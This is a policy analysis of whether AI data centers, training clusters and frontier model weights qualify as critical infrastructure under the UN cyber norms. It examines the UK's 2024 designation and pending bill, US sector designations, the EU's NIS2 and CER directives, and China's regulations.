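# Whether AI Data Centers, Training Clusters and Frontier Models Count as Critical Infrastructure under the UN Cyber Norms

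## What the UN norms say about critical infrastructure

The UN cyber norms are eleven voluntary, non-binding norms of responsible state behavior in the use of information and communications technologies (ICT), the UN's term for what most people call cyber. Experts from 20 governments agreed on them in 2015. Three of the norms deal with critical infrastructure, meaning the systems and facilities that a society's vital functions depend on, such as power grids, hospitals and payment systems. In outline, a state should not damage another state's critical infrastructure by cyber means, should protect its own, and should answer appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack.

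The 2015 text does not mention artificial intelligence. Whether the norms cover the data centers, chips and models behind AI therefore depends on how their general wording applies and, above all, on what each government treats as critical, a choice the experts left to governments.

### From an expert group to a General Assembly resolution

The norms grew out of a series of small expert groups convened by the General Assembly. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a chapter published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, traces the work to 2010, when one group reported that states had no shared understanding of how norms applied to their use of ICT. The next group concluded in 2013 that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in this field. The group that met between July 2014 and June 2015 then wrote the eleven norms. Its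 members came from 20 states, including the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Brazil and Kenya. They reached consensus on the text, which became the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015).

A report by 20 experts does not commit anyone else, so the UN General Assembly took it up. Russia introduced a draft resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015), whose sponsors included the United States and China. The draft welcomed the report and called on member states "to be guided in their use of information and communications technologies" by it. The Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 70/237 on December 23, 2015, without a vote.

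How much agreement that represents is debatable. The phrase "to be guided by" is loose, and no government cast a recorded vote for any single norm, though none asked for a vote either. Johanna Weaver, Australia's expert in a later group, treated the resolution as an endorsement by every UN member in her commentary on all eleven norms (Weaver 2020, *Submission of Australia's independent expert*).

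Some governments have since questioned the norms. According to Kastelic, Cuba and Iran objected in the 2021–2025 UN working group that too few states had taken part in the drafting. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua doubted that voluntary norms could keep the peace, and Russia proposed a binding treaty. States including Canada, Germany and the United States opposed a treaty, arguing that the real problem was poor compliance with what states had already agreed. No state went on record against the norms themselves.

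### What "voluntary, non-binding" means

A state that breaks a treaty bears legal responsibility for an internationally wrongful act, but a state that disregards one of the eleven norms bears no such responsibility unless the same conduct also breaks a rule of international law. In the 2015 report, the experts described the norms as reflecting the international community's expectations and as standards by which states can assess one another's activities and intentions. They added that the norms are not meant to "limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law". States confirmed in the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) that the norms do not replace or alter binding rights and obligations.

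The norms still carry political weight. A government that ignores one risks public blame, and critics can point out that it had accepted the norm. The United States said in a 2016 statement that the norms could in time become customary international law if states came to treat them as legally required and behaved accordingly. It said states should therefore be careful about which norms they commit to. The statement is reproduced in *Voluntary, non-binding norms of responsible state behavior*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

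In a 2020 statement in the same collection, the United States said that Defense Department lawyers advise on how a proposed cyber operation would affect American efforts to promote the norms, including the one on critical infrastructure. It called the norms important political commitments but conceded that fitting them into tactical operations was still "a work in progress".

### The wording of norms (f), (g) and (h)

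The experts lettered the norms (a) to (k). Under norm (f), a state should not "conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" that is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and that either "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or "otherwise impairs" the use and operation of that infrastructure "to provide services to the public".

Norm (g) concerns a state's own territory. Each state should take "appropriate measures" against ICT threats to its critical infrastructure, with an earlier General Assembly resolution in mind: 58/199, on protecting critical information infrastructure.

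Under norm (h), states should respond to "appropriate requests for assistance" from a state whose critical infrastructure is the target of malicious ICT acts. They should also respond to appropriate requests to mitigate such activity coming from their own territory, with due regard for sovereignty. Under the later guidance, a state should offer what help it has the capacity and resources to give, but it is not expected to guarantee a result.

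Norm (f) is the only one of the three that asks states to refrain from something, and its single long sentence contains six conditions.

1. A state carries out the activity or knowingly supports it. Criminals who act alone fall outside norm (f). Weaver reads "knowingly support" as a bar on evasion through proxies, meaning hackers who work for a government without belonging to it.
2. The means are ICT. A missile, a drone or a saboteur with bolt cutters may wreck the same building, and norm (f) has no bearing on any of them.
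3. The activity breaches the state's obligations under international law. In Weaver's account this takes two findings: that the act is attributable to the state under international law, and that it violates a treaty or a customary rule.
4. The state acts intentionally. Malicious code that escapes its target and disables a hospital by accident would be hard to bring under norm (f). The adverb stands next to "damages", however, and the grammar does not settle whether it also governs "otherwise impairs".
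5. The target is critical infrastructure, a term that the experts left undefined in 2015.
6. The result is damage to the infrastructure, or an impairment of its use and operation to provide services to the public. Spying that copies data and disturbs nothing produces neither.

All six must hold. An operation that fails one may still be unlawful, or may conflict with another norm, such as norm (c), under which states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts.

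The mention of the public matters a good deal for AI. On the most natural reading, it applies only to impairment. The norm would then cover a state's deliberate damage to a critical facility even if no member of the public lost a service, but it would cover an interruption of the facility's work only if a service to the public suffered.

The condition about international law limits norm (f) to conduct that the law already forbids. The experts left this condition out of the summary at the front of the 2015 report, where the recommendation reads as a plain ban on harming critical infrastructure. The version that the United States was promoting, according to its 2016 statement, didn't include the condition either. Norm (f) still singles out one class of target and gives governments agreed words for condemning attacks on it. But anyone who wants to apply it must first show a breach of international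 law, and states disagree about which cyber operations amount to one.

States have also taken different views on whether norm (f) applies in wartime. The 2016 American statement described the UN norms as applying in peacetime, to activity outside armed conflict. The wording of norm (f) does not include that limit, and Kastelic reports that several delegations later cited cyber incidents in armed conflicts as examples of states not following the norms.

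Governments still have to interpret several of the terms themselves. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has drawn up a checklist to help its members put the norms into practice. For norm (f), ASEAN (2025) includes a step in which states work out their national interpretations of "knowingly support", damage, impairment and critical infrastructure. Two members could both follow the checklist and still disagree about whether the norm covered a particular incident.

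### Paragraphs 42 to 46 of the 2021 expert report

Another group, with experts from 25 states, wrote guidance on each of the eleven norms in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), document A/76/135 (the "2021 expert report"). The General Assembly welcomed the report in resolution 76/19. Paragraphs 42 to 46 of the report cover norm (f).

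The experts began by explaining, in paragraph 42, that harm to critical infrastructure can cascade through a country, a region or the world, and can escalate and possibly lead to conflict. In paragraph 43, they described such infrastructure as a national asset and the backbone of a society's vital functions, so serious damage could kill people and hurt a state's economy, politics and security.

Most of the AI question depends on one sentence in paragraph 44: "each State determines which infrastructures or sectors it deems critical within its jurisdiction". Each state does so according to its own priorities and methods of categorization. The experts set no minimum test, created no international register and gave no UN body the power to confirm or reject a choice. A designation is a government's formal decision to treat a sector, service or facility as critical. The experts tied the sentence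 to norm (g), the duty to protect one's own infrastructure, but placed it in the guidance on norm (f). The words "within its jurisdiction" suggest that the state where a facility stands decides whether it is critical, not a foreign government planning an operation against it, though the consequences of that arrangement are not straightforward.

The examples come in paragraph 45. The experts had finished their work during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they put health care and medical facilities first. Other sectors that provide essential services to the public "can include" the following:

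- energy and power generation
- water and sanitation
- education
- commercial and financial services
- transportation
- telecommunications
- electoral processes

They added infrastructure that serves several states at once, such as the technical systems essential to the general availability or integrity of the internet.

The examples come with a caveat that the list "by no means precludes States from designating other infrastructures as critical" and does not condone malicious activity against categories it leaves out. The second point addresses a concern Weaver had described a year earlier: some governments were reluctant to emphasize particular sectors in case others took silence about the rest as permission. She suggested that if the group did name sectors, it should attach a disclaimer on both points, and the final wording closely follows her suggestion.

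In paragraph 46, the experts encouraged states that run cyber operations to adopt policies and laws to keep any activity likely to affect another state's critical infrastructure, or the delivery of its essential public services, consistent with norm (f) and subject to "comprehensive review and oversight". Under this guidance, a state planning an operation should consider beforehand what people depend on the target for.

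States negotiating the UN working group's 2024 progress report again compromised by pairing specific examples with respect for each state's authority to define its own critical sectors, according to Digital Watch's *OEWG adopts third annual progress report (APR)*. In the 2025 final report, states called deciding which sectors are critical "each State's prerogative."

### Where AI and data centers stand in the UN texts

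Paragraph 45 does not list AI or data centers among its examples. The omission proves little, because the experts caution that states may designate infrastructure that is not listed and that leaving something out does not permit attacks on it.

An AI data center that carries telecommunications traffic, or whose failure would threaten the general availability of the internet, plausibly belongs to a sector already on the list. The norms could also cover a data center indirectly. If a hospital or bank runs its systems there, an operation that shuts the building down impairs health care or financial services, whatever the legal status of the building itself. Neither argument applies well to a facility that only develops new models.

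In the 2025 final report, which addresses the subject more directly, states voiced concern that data centers, cloud computing services, industrial control systems, 5G networks and several other technologies are increasingly vulnerable to malicious ICT activity with potentially widespread consequences. They also underscored the need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems and the data used to train them. Both statements appear in the chapter on threats. They are evidence that governments see a danger, but they do not designate anything as critical infrastructure.

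South Africa proposed a new norm against "AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems", which would have covered AI systems whether or not they counted as critical infrastructure. Kastelic lists it among many proposals for new norms, none of which won consensus. States had agreed that they could develop new norms while carrying out the existing ones, but most of those that spoke in 2023 thought the existing eleven were enough.

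The discussion has moved to the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum on ICT security that began work in 2026. It held its first substantive plenary in New York from July 20 to 24 (EEAS, *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*, 2026). A speaker at the plenary listed critical infrastructure and artificial intelligence among the issues before delegates, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. The Mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from December 7 to 11, 2026 (Global Partners Digital, 2026).

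### Data centers, training clusters and models

"AI infrastructure" is a loose phrase, and it covers things that norm (f) may treat differently.

An AI data center houses computers that train AI models, run them for users, or both. It also contains the power supply, cooling and network equipment that keep the computers working. An intruder who gains control of the cooling system can stop the computers without touching any AI software.

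Training creates or improves a model. Computers repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers until the model's output fits the training data well. Training the largest models occupies many thousands of chips, often for weeks or months, and the chips continuously exchange results over fast connections. A training cluster is a large group of chips linked this way. It may fill a data center or one hall of it, and its owner can often switch the chips to other work once training ends.

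Training produces numbers called model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. This is the part users interact with, for instance when a doctor's software uses a model to summarize a patient's file. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so models lose the label as newer ones overtake them.

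Of these, the data center fits norm (f) most easily. It stands in one place under one government's jurisdiction, and that government can designate it as critical infrastructure much as it would a power station. If the data center runs inference for hospitals, banks or ministries, an operation that shuts it down immediately interrupts services to the public.

A training cluster may serve nobody outside the company that runs it until the new model is ready. Suppose a foreign state secretly corrupts a training run, and the developer loses two months. The public has lost no service, so norm (f) could apply only if the operation counts as damage to critical infrastructure. Burned-out chips or power equipment are damage in the ordinary sense. The experts did not say, in 2015 or in 2021, whether corrupted model weights on undamaged machines also qualify.

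A frontier model is an even more unusual piece of infrastructure because it is a file that its owner can copy. Stealing the weights neither damages nor impairs the model, since the original still works. Deleting one copy has little effect if the developer keeps others. Secretly altering the weights so that the model gives bad answers to everyone who relies on it looks much more like the impairment that norm (f) describes. Even then, it may be unclear which state's designation counts, because a company in one country can run the same model from data centers in several others, and paragraph 44 refers only to infrastructure within a state's own jurisdiction.

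## The United Kingdom's listing of data centers in 2024

On September 12, 2024, the British government designated the country's data centers as critical national infrastructure, the British term for what the UN experts call critical infrastructure. Paragraph 44 of the 2021 expert report leaves this choice to each state. The government made the designation in a single ministerial statement, without changing any law. A bill that would put legal duties on the larger data centers was still before Parliament at the start of December 2026.

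### The announcement

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, designated "UK data infrastructure" as critical national infrastructure in written statement HCWS89, UK Parliament's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024). The term covered physical data centers and cloud infrastructure, the computing that customers rent over the internet, and the designation put both in the same category as energy and water. The government made data infrastructure a sub-sector of communications and gave the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology responsibility for it. No sector had gained the status since space and defense in 2015, as Alsop reported in *Data centres to be given massive boost* (2024).

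Kyle's reasons for the listing were that essential services run on data infrastructure, that the data in it is valuable enough to attract cyber and physical attacks, and that floods and heatwaves can knock a site out. He mentioned AI once in the statement, saying that data infrastructure will matter more as "technologies like AI require greater data centre and cloud capacity". He treated AI as a source of demand for buildings and servers, and did not mention AI models, training or AI developers.

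Kyle promised operators practical help through closer contact between government and the industry, and a review of how operators already manage their risks and where they might need assistance. According to the publicity around the announcement, the government would also set up a dedicated data infrastructure team and give operators priority access to the security agencies. It also promised support during "critical incidents", according to ITPro's *Data centers will now be classed as critical national infrastructure*.

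### The British test for critical national infrastructure

The UK decides what is critical by asking what would follow from losing it. The official definition, which the National Protective Security Authority publishes, takes in facilities, systems, sites, networks and processes, along with the essential workers who run them. Any of these counts as critical national infrastructure if its loss or compromise could lead to at least one of two results:

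- major harm to the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services, taking account of significant economic or social effects and including services whose failure could cost many lives
- a significant effect on national security, national defense or the functioning of the state

This test applies to particular pieces of infrastructure. A sector can be on the British list even if many of its sites are not critical, and the government does not publish the names of those that are. Kyle's statement is broader because it designates data infrastructure as a class, with no minimum size and no exception for any kind of use. It covers a server hall that backs up one retailer's stock records, though the hall would surely fail the test if officials assessed it alone. Foreign governments can see only the public wording, which covers data centers in general.

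### A status without legal duties

The designation of data centers as critical national infrastructure imposed no obligations on anyone. *Data centres*, a UK government factsheet updated in March 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, states that "there are currently no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience".

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, Britain's general cybersecurity law for essential services, already required cloud computing providers to manage risks and report serious incidents before the 2024 designation. Those duties do not depend on the designation. The regulations did not cover the companies that supply the building, electricity and cooling for data centers.

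Officials illustrated the danger with an outage that involved no attacker. During a heatwave in July 2022, two data centers serving one National Health Service (NHS) trust failed, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. The trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs. The factsheet also says that ten operators take 80 percent of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of live capacity, so a hostile state would not need to hit many targets to cause widespread effects in Britain.

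### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* in Parliament in November 2025 to amend the 2018 regulations. Lawyers at Gowling WLG wrote in *Regulating data centres* that the bill "brings to life" the 2024 designation. Under clause 4, providing a data center service in the UK counts as an "essential service" if the site is large enough. The service consists of supplying a physical structure where IT equipment can operate, along with supporting infrastructure such as power, cooling or security.

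The bill measures a data center's size by its "rated IT load", the maximum power available to the computing equipment inside it. It covers data centers that serve outside customers at 1 megawatt or more, and those that a company runs solely for its own use, which it calls enterprise data centers, at 10 megawatts or more. Operators established abroad have the same duties for sites in Britain as domestic operators.

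Neither figure is high by AI standards. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), put total British capacity at about 2,000 megawatts and reported that the government had named five "AI Growth Zones", places able to support data centers of more than 500 megawatts. A data center of that size would be more than fifty times the own-use threshold.

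The thresholds exclude some small data centers, even though one might hold the only working copy of a system that several hospitals need. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, to let the regulator bring in a data center of any size if an incident there would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. The amendment would have moved the bill closer to the British test, which is based on consequences and has no minimum wattage.

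The bill also covers data centers run by or for the Crown. It exempts the Security Service, the Secret Intelligence Service and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as well as commercial services to government insofar as they handle information classified as secret or top secret.

An operator above the threshold would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to its network and information systems, prevent incidents and limit their effects. It would also have to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, within three months. After a serious incident, it would have to notify Ofcom within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both reports at the same time as Ofcom, and the operator would have to warn customers the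 incident had probably affected.

The government defined a reportable data center incident broadly, to include near misses that could have had a significant impact and interruptions that don't affect the computer networks, such as a cooling failure. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting the words "could have had", which would have excluded near misses. Reports of near misses could alert a regulator that a foreign state had gained access to a data center's control systems before anything broke.

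The bill as introduced would make the technology secretary and Ofcom joint authorities for data centers, with Ofcom doing the day-to-day work. Ofcom could demand information, interview staff, and enter and inspect premises. It could also fine operators, including for each day a breach continued. The bill as introduced capped penalties at £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for more serious breaches, and at £10 million or 2 percent for the rest. A separate part would let the technology secretary give regulated companies directions when a threat to their systems put national security at risk.

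None of this was law by early December 2026. The UK Parliament page for the bill shows that the House of Commons passed it on June 16, 2026, and that a Lords committee began detailed scrutiny on September 1. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to take the bill up again on December 7, as reported in Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes an act, the data center duties will not start until ministers bring them into force through secondary legislation, which they plan to write after a consultation.

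### Three test cases

#### A commercial facility that runs models for hospitals

Suppose a company owns a 20-megawatt data center in England and rents space to a firm whose AI models summarize patient records for hospitals. Both the designation and the bill cover the data center because it is a physical facility, its failure would disrupt health care, and its capacity is twenty times the threshold for sites that serve outside customers.

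The data center provisions apply to whoever provides the building and its supporting systems. A firm that only runs models there could still come under the bill, which would let regulators designate "critical suppliers", companies on which a regulated service depends. The government's main example is a supplier of pathology services to the NHS. A cyberattack on that supplier in June 2024 led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. A firm whose models hospitals could not quickly replace would be a similar supplier, but it would have no duties as a critical supplier until a regulator designated it.

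Ownership can also affect whether the building is covered. If a hospital trust runs a data center purely for itself, the 10-megawatt threshold applies, and few hospitals would come near it. The trust would still have to protect the systems it relies on, because the 2018 regulations already cover NHS trusts.

#### A facility used only for training

A developer might own a 100-megawatt site in Britain, train its own models there and serve no customers from it. The wording of the 2024 statement includes this site, since it covers physical data centers whatever they compute. Kyle's reasons fit it less well, because a month-long outage there would not disrupt any hospital or bank. Under the British test, the government would probably have to rely on the second result, an effect on national security or the functioning of the state, and that would depend on what the model was for.

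The bill would clearly cover the site, because it is an enterprise data center well above 10 megawatts. The developer would owe the same duties as the operator of a hospital's cloud. If the developer let even one outside customer use the machines, the lower threshold of 1 megawatt would apply. The bill would not cover a university with a 3-megawatt training cluster for its own researchers, although the wording of the designation would.

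The duties suit a training site imperfectly because the drafters wrote them with continuity of service in mind. Shutting down the cooling would be a reportable incident, but corrupting the model during training might not be if the building, power and network all kept working. The operator would then have to decide whether the corruption was another kind of incident with a significant impact in the UK, a category the government has left to be defined in secondary legislation.

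#### A developer that rents its computing

Many developers own no data center and instead rent chips from a cloud company, train a model on them and sell access to it over the internet. The 2024 designation covers the rented machines if they are in the UK, but not the developer or its model.

The bill's data center clauses do not cover the developer either, because it does not provide a building. The closest fit in the bill as introduced is the definition of a cloud computing service, which covers remote, on-demand access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources" and includes software among its examples. A model sold by subscription arguably meets that definition. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of regulated digital services to find out whether the list already included large language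 models and AI agents.

In a Commons committee in February 2026, the minister resisted members' amendments on AI risks in incident reports. The minister said that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming one source of risk would give it undue priority (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). The government had shifted its position by October 19, when it tabled its own amendment to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and stop them from recurring (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

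The reach of that amendment is disputed. In the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Smith added that if an energy company or a data center used a model, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published a month after the amendment appeared, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still counted the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British AI rules.

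Even on Smith's reading, the October clause is mainly about AI as a cause of cyber incidents, whereas critical infrastructure is designated because society depends on it and would suffer from its loss. Only the critical supplier route covers models on that basis, and it applies to one supplier at a time. Britain has not designated frontier models as critical national infrastructure.

### What the listing means for norms (f) and (g)

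The designation meets one of the six conditions in norm (f). Because the British government has publicly said that it regards data centers as critical, a foreign government that carried out a cyber operation against one in Britain could hardly argue later that it took the target for an ordinary commercial building. However, Kyle was addressing Parliament, and his statement does not refer to the UN norms. How much weight other states must give to such a decision is a separate question.

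The remaining conditions must still be met. A shutdown of the facility that serves hospitals could meet them, while an operation against the training site would probably have to cause damage to do so. The developer that rents its machines benefits from the designation only indirectly, when its model runs in a British data center, because an attack on that center is an attack on designated infrastructure. The designation does not cover a data center in Texas, even if every user of the model running there is a British hospital.

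The UK itself has more to do under norm (g). By calling data centers critical, the government accepted that it should take appropriate measures to protect them from cyber threats. Each state can choose its own measures, and advice, a dedicated team and access to the security agencies all count. But the government has described the absence of minimum requirements as a "regulatory gap" that leaves data infrastructure exposed, so it would struggle to argue that those measures were enough.

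The bill would close most of that gap. Sites below the thresholds would still be designated but would not be subject to the new data center duties. Britain would have to meet norm (g) for those sites by other means, such as advice or the rules that already apply to their customers. For a large AI training site, the government's commitment under norm (g) dates from September 2024, but the operator's legal duty to secure the building depends on regulations that ministers have not yet made.

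## How the United States, the European Union, China and others classify AI computing

Britain has publicly put all of its data centers in one class. The United States classifies by broad sector and the European Union by type of service, while China's regulators pick out individual networks and systems. Australia looks at who a data center's customers are, and Singapore has legislated for providers of cloud and data center services. These differences matter most for clusters that only train models, since they may have no outside customers.

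### The American definition

The U.S. Code defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital to the country that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, economic security, or public health or safety. Congress adopted this wording in 2001, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* still lists defining and identifying such infrastructure among the "enduring" difficulties of American policy.

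The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22, 2024), the current presidential policy, repeats the definition and explains its terms. An asset can be a facility, a network, a process or "information", physical or virtual, that enables an organization's services, functions or capabilities. Model weights fit that wording. A frontier model could therefore be critical infrastructure under American law if losing it would debilitate the whole country, but that test would be hard to meet for a model with backup copies. The definition also mentions incapacity and destruction but not theft, so harm from a rival copying the weights does not count toward the test.

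The definition does not require the public to use the asset. A training cluster with no outside customers could qualify if its loss would gravely weaken national security or the economy, though the government would have to make that case for the particular cluster.

### Sixteen sectors and a disputed designation

NSM-22 divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, the same sixteen that President Biden had put to President Putin in 2021 as off limits to cyberattack:

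- chemicals, critical manufacturing, and the defense industrial base
- energy, dams, nuclear facilities, and water
- communications and information technology
- financial services, commercial facilities, and transportation
- food and agriculture, health care, emergency services, and government services

Each US critical infrastructure sector has at least one lead department, called a Sector Risk Management Agency, which handles the government's daily dealings with companies in that sector. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the lead for the information technology and communications sectors.

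Two think tank reports disagree about the status of data centers under NSM-22. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says that the data center industry has no designation under the memorandum. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) says that it "designated data centers as a critical part of U.S. infrastructure".

The memorandum shows that Lee is wrong. It created no new sector, and neither "data center" nor "artificial intelligence" appears in its 22 pages. *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, a summary by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates the whole effort, says that the memorandum "reaffirms" the sixteen existing sectors.

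But the American Security Project reads too much into the omission when it concludes that no federal agency is responsible for data centers. Later in the same report, it says more accurately that AI data centers fall under various existing sectors with different lead agencies. The United States has no single agency or set of rules for all of them. For example, a cloud data center that runs software for banks and hospitals plausibly belongs to information technology, and one that a telephone company operates could belong to communications.

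A facility in a critical infrastructure sector counts as critical only if it is vital enough to meet the statutory definition. CISA keeps a list of "Systemically Important Entities", organizations that control infrastructure whose disruption could cause cascading harm nationwide. Under the memorandum, the list "will not be made available to the public". Although the sectors are public, a foreign government therefore cannot look up whether a particular cloud company or AI developer is on the list.

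President Trump ordered a review of NSM-22, the US national security memorandum on critical infrastructure, in March 2025. In August 2026 the United States still had sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

### Proposals for an American AI sector

The American Security Project wants AI data centers to become the seventeenth sector, with federal minimum standards for cyber and physical security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) goes further. The advocacy group would create a sector for AI as a whole, made up of four parts:

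- model development, including model weights and the laboratories that train them
- the data centers and other facilities that run AI workloads
- the design and manufacture of AI chips
- the platforms that deliver models to users

The two proposals would treat frontier models differently. Under the first, a training site would belong to a designated sector because it is an AI data center, but the developer's weights would have no separate status. The second names the weights and the developer directly.

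NSM-22 has the secretary of homeland security review the list of sectors periodically and make recommendations to the president. For judging candidates, CISA proposed a framework with four conditions:

1. The proposed sector is a collection of assets, systems or networks with common functions.
2. Its disruption would be debilitating for national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
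4. It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that a designation brings.

The second condition is the hardest to show for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees reported using AI applications daily or several times a week. This is better evidence of how often they use AI than of how much they depend on it, because many of them could work without it for some days. The American Security Project provides stronger evidence of dependence. It counted more than 440 public-sector uses in which AI output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. Even in those cases, the harm from an outage would depend on whether officials could switch to another model or do the work themselves.

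The argument is stronger because only a few developers supply the models on which other companies build. One compromised model could therefore affect hospitals, banks and government offices at the same time. This is a reason to worry about models as well as data centers, and it is the main advantage of the broader proposal.

On the third condition, supporters have to explain why AI should be added as a sector when other candidates were not. CISA put forward space systems and the bioeconomy for assessment, but President Biden added neither in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that space already had regulators while AI has none equal to its risks, and that AI faces unusual threats such as poisoned training data and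 stolen weights. This answer deals well with the bioeconomy but is weaker on space, because the group's own case rests on how deeply AI is embedded in every other sector, and officials gave a similar reason for leaving space out.

Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that companies in a designated sector can get incident response, security software and current threat intelligence from the government, often for free. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects designation to bring obligations too, including incident reports under a 2022 law. The group proposes CISA as the lead agency.

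Critics object to the category of critical infrastructure itself. Auburn University (2025) argues in an issue brief that the United States has broadened the term so much over thirty years that it no longer helps set priorities. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University calls the framework "a rickety construction" under which nearly anything can count as critical, and considers it unfit for regulating AI. This criticism applies directly to the binding security standards that two think tanks have proposed, because a sector this broad would include companies with very different risks. It has less force against a designation meant mainly for sharing intelligence and organizing help.

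Hayden predicted another obstacle, that government departments would fight over which one should lead, noting that Commerce and Treasury have both taken a larger part in AI policy. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, said the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so copying their structure would not guarantee much.

CISA has meanwhile been moving away from sectors. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency would concentrate on the "crown jewels", the particular systems adversaries are most likely to target. In July 2026 DHS introduced ANCHOR-CI, an arrangement for working with infrastructure companies. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reports that it replaces one the Trump administration abolished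 in 2025, a decision that experts and operators protested. Hayden said that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

CISA could therefore add an AI developer to the information technology sector without a new presidential memorandum. That looks like the easier route, although it would leave other governments unsure of the status of developers CISA had not added.

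### The European Union: types of service and company size

The EU relies on two directives from December 2022, which member states must write into national law. NIS2 covers cybersecurity, and the Critical Entities Resilience directive (CER) covers disruption of every kind, from floods to sabotage.

NIS2 covers providers of cloud computing and data center services that operate in the EU and are at least medium-sized, which generally means having 50 or more staff, or both a turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. This threshold is based on the size of the company, whereas the one in Britain's bill is based on the electrical capacity of the building. Large providers are classed as "essential" entities and are supervised more closely than medium-sized ones, which are classed as "important" entities. The duties apply to any company that meets these criteria, without an official having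 to designate it.

The preamble to NIS2 excludes data centers that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A developer that trained models at its own site in France, and sold no computing from it, would not be providing a data center service. If the developer also sold cloud computing, its training site would be covered, because NIS2 makes a covered company secure the systems it uses for its own operations as well as those that serve customers. Two identical training clusters could have different statuses depending on what else their owners sell. A cluster in a rented hall would benefit from the landlord's duties whatever its owner sells.

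NIS2 does not mention AI models as a category. The EU defines cloud computing in almost the same words as the British bill, so it is as unclear as in Britain whether a model sold over the internet counts as a cloud service.

Under CER, member states select which entities count as critical. They had until July 17, 2026 to do so in eleven sectors, including digital infrastructure. To select an entity, a government must find that it provides an essential service, that it operates and has its infrastructure in the country, and that an incident would cause significant disruption. Officials consider, among other things, how many people use the service, which other sectors depend on it and whether alternatives exist.

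Of the two directives, only CER defines critical infrastructure, as the assets, facilities, equipment, networks or systems necessary to provide an essential service. A cluster used only for training would be unlikely to meet this definition, however valuable the model, unless a government could show that an existing service depended on it. Selection under CER matters to cloud and data center providers mostly because it makes them "essential" under NIS2 whatever their size. CER leaves most of their security duties to NIS2.

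Many member states were late in adopting NIS2, and the European Commission sent formal warnings to nineteen of them in May 2025. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments, largely to simplify compliance and to clarify which country supervises a company that operates in several. Governments must keep lists of the entities covered by NIS2 and CER, but neither directive requires them to publish the names. Outsiders can often tell from a company's business and size that NIS2 applies to it, but they cannot tell whether CER does, because that depends on an official's judgment.

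### China: decisions by sector regulators

China uses the term "critical information infrastructure". Its Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and detailed regulations from the State Council, its cabinet, followed in September 2021. The regulations cover important network facilities and information systems in fields such as public communications and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services, e-government and the defense industry. Those in other fields also qualify if their destruction, loss of function or a data leak could seriously endanger national security, the economy, people's livelihoods or the public interest.

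In China, the department that supervises each field writes its own rules for identifying critical systems. It must weigh how important a system is to the field's core business, how much harm an incident could do, and how other fields would be affected. It then applies the rules, notifies the operators it has chosen and informs the Ministry of Public Security. If a system changes significantly, the operator must report the change, and the department decides again whether the system is critical.

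A commercial data center can therefore be critical information infrastructure, but it is not automatically classified that way. Lee notes that the 2016 law required data centers to defend against domestic and foreign threats, but this is a general duty of network operators and does not make every data center critical information infrastructure.

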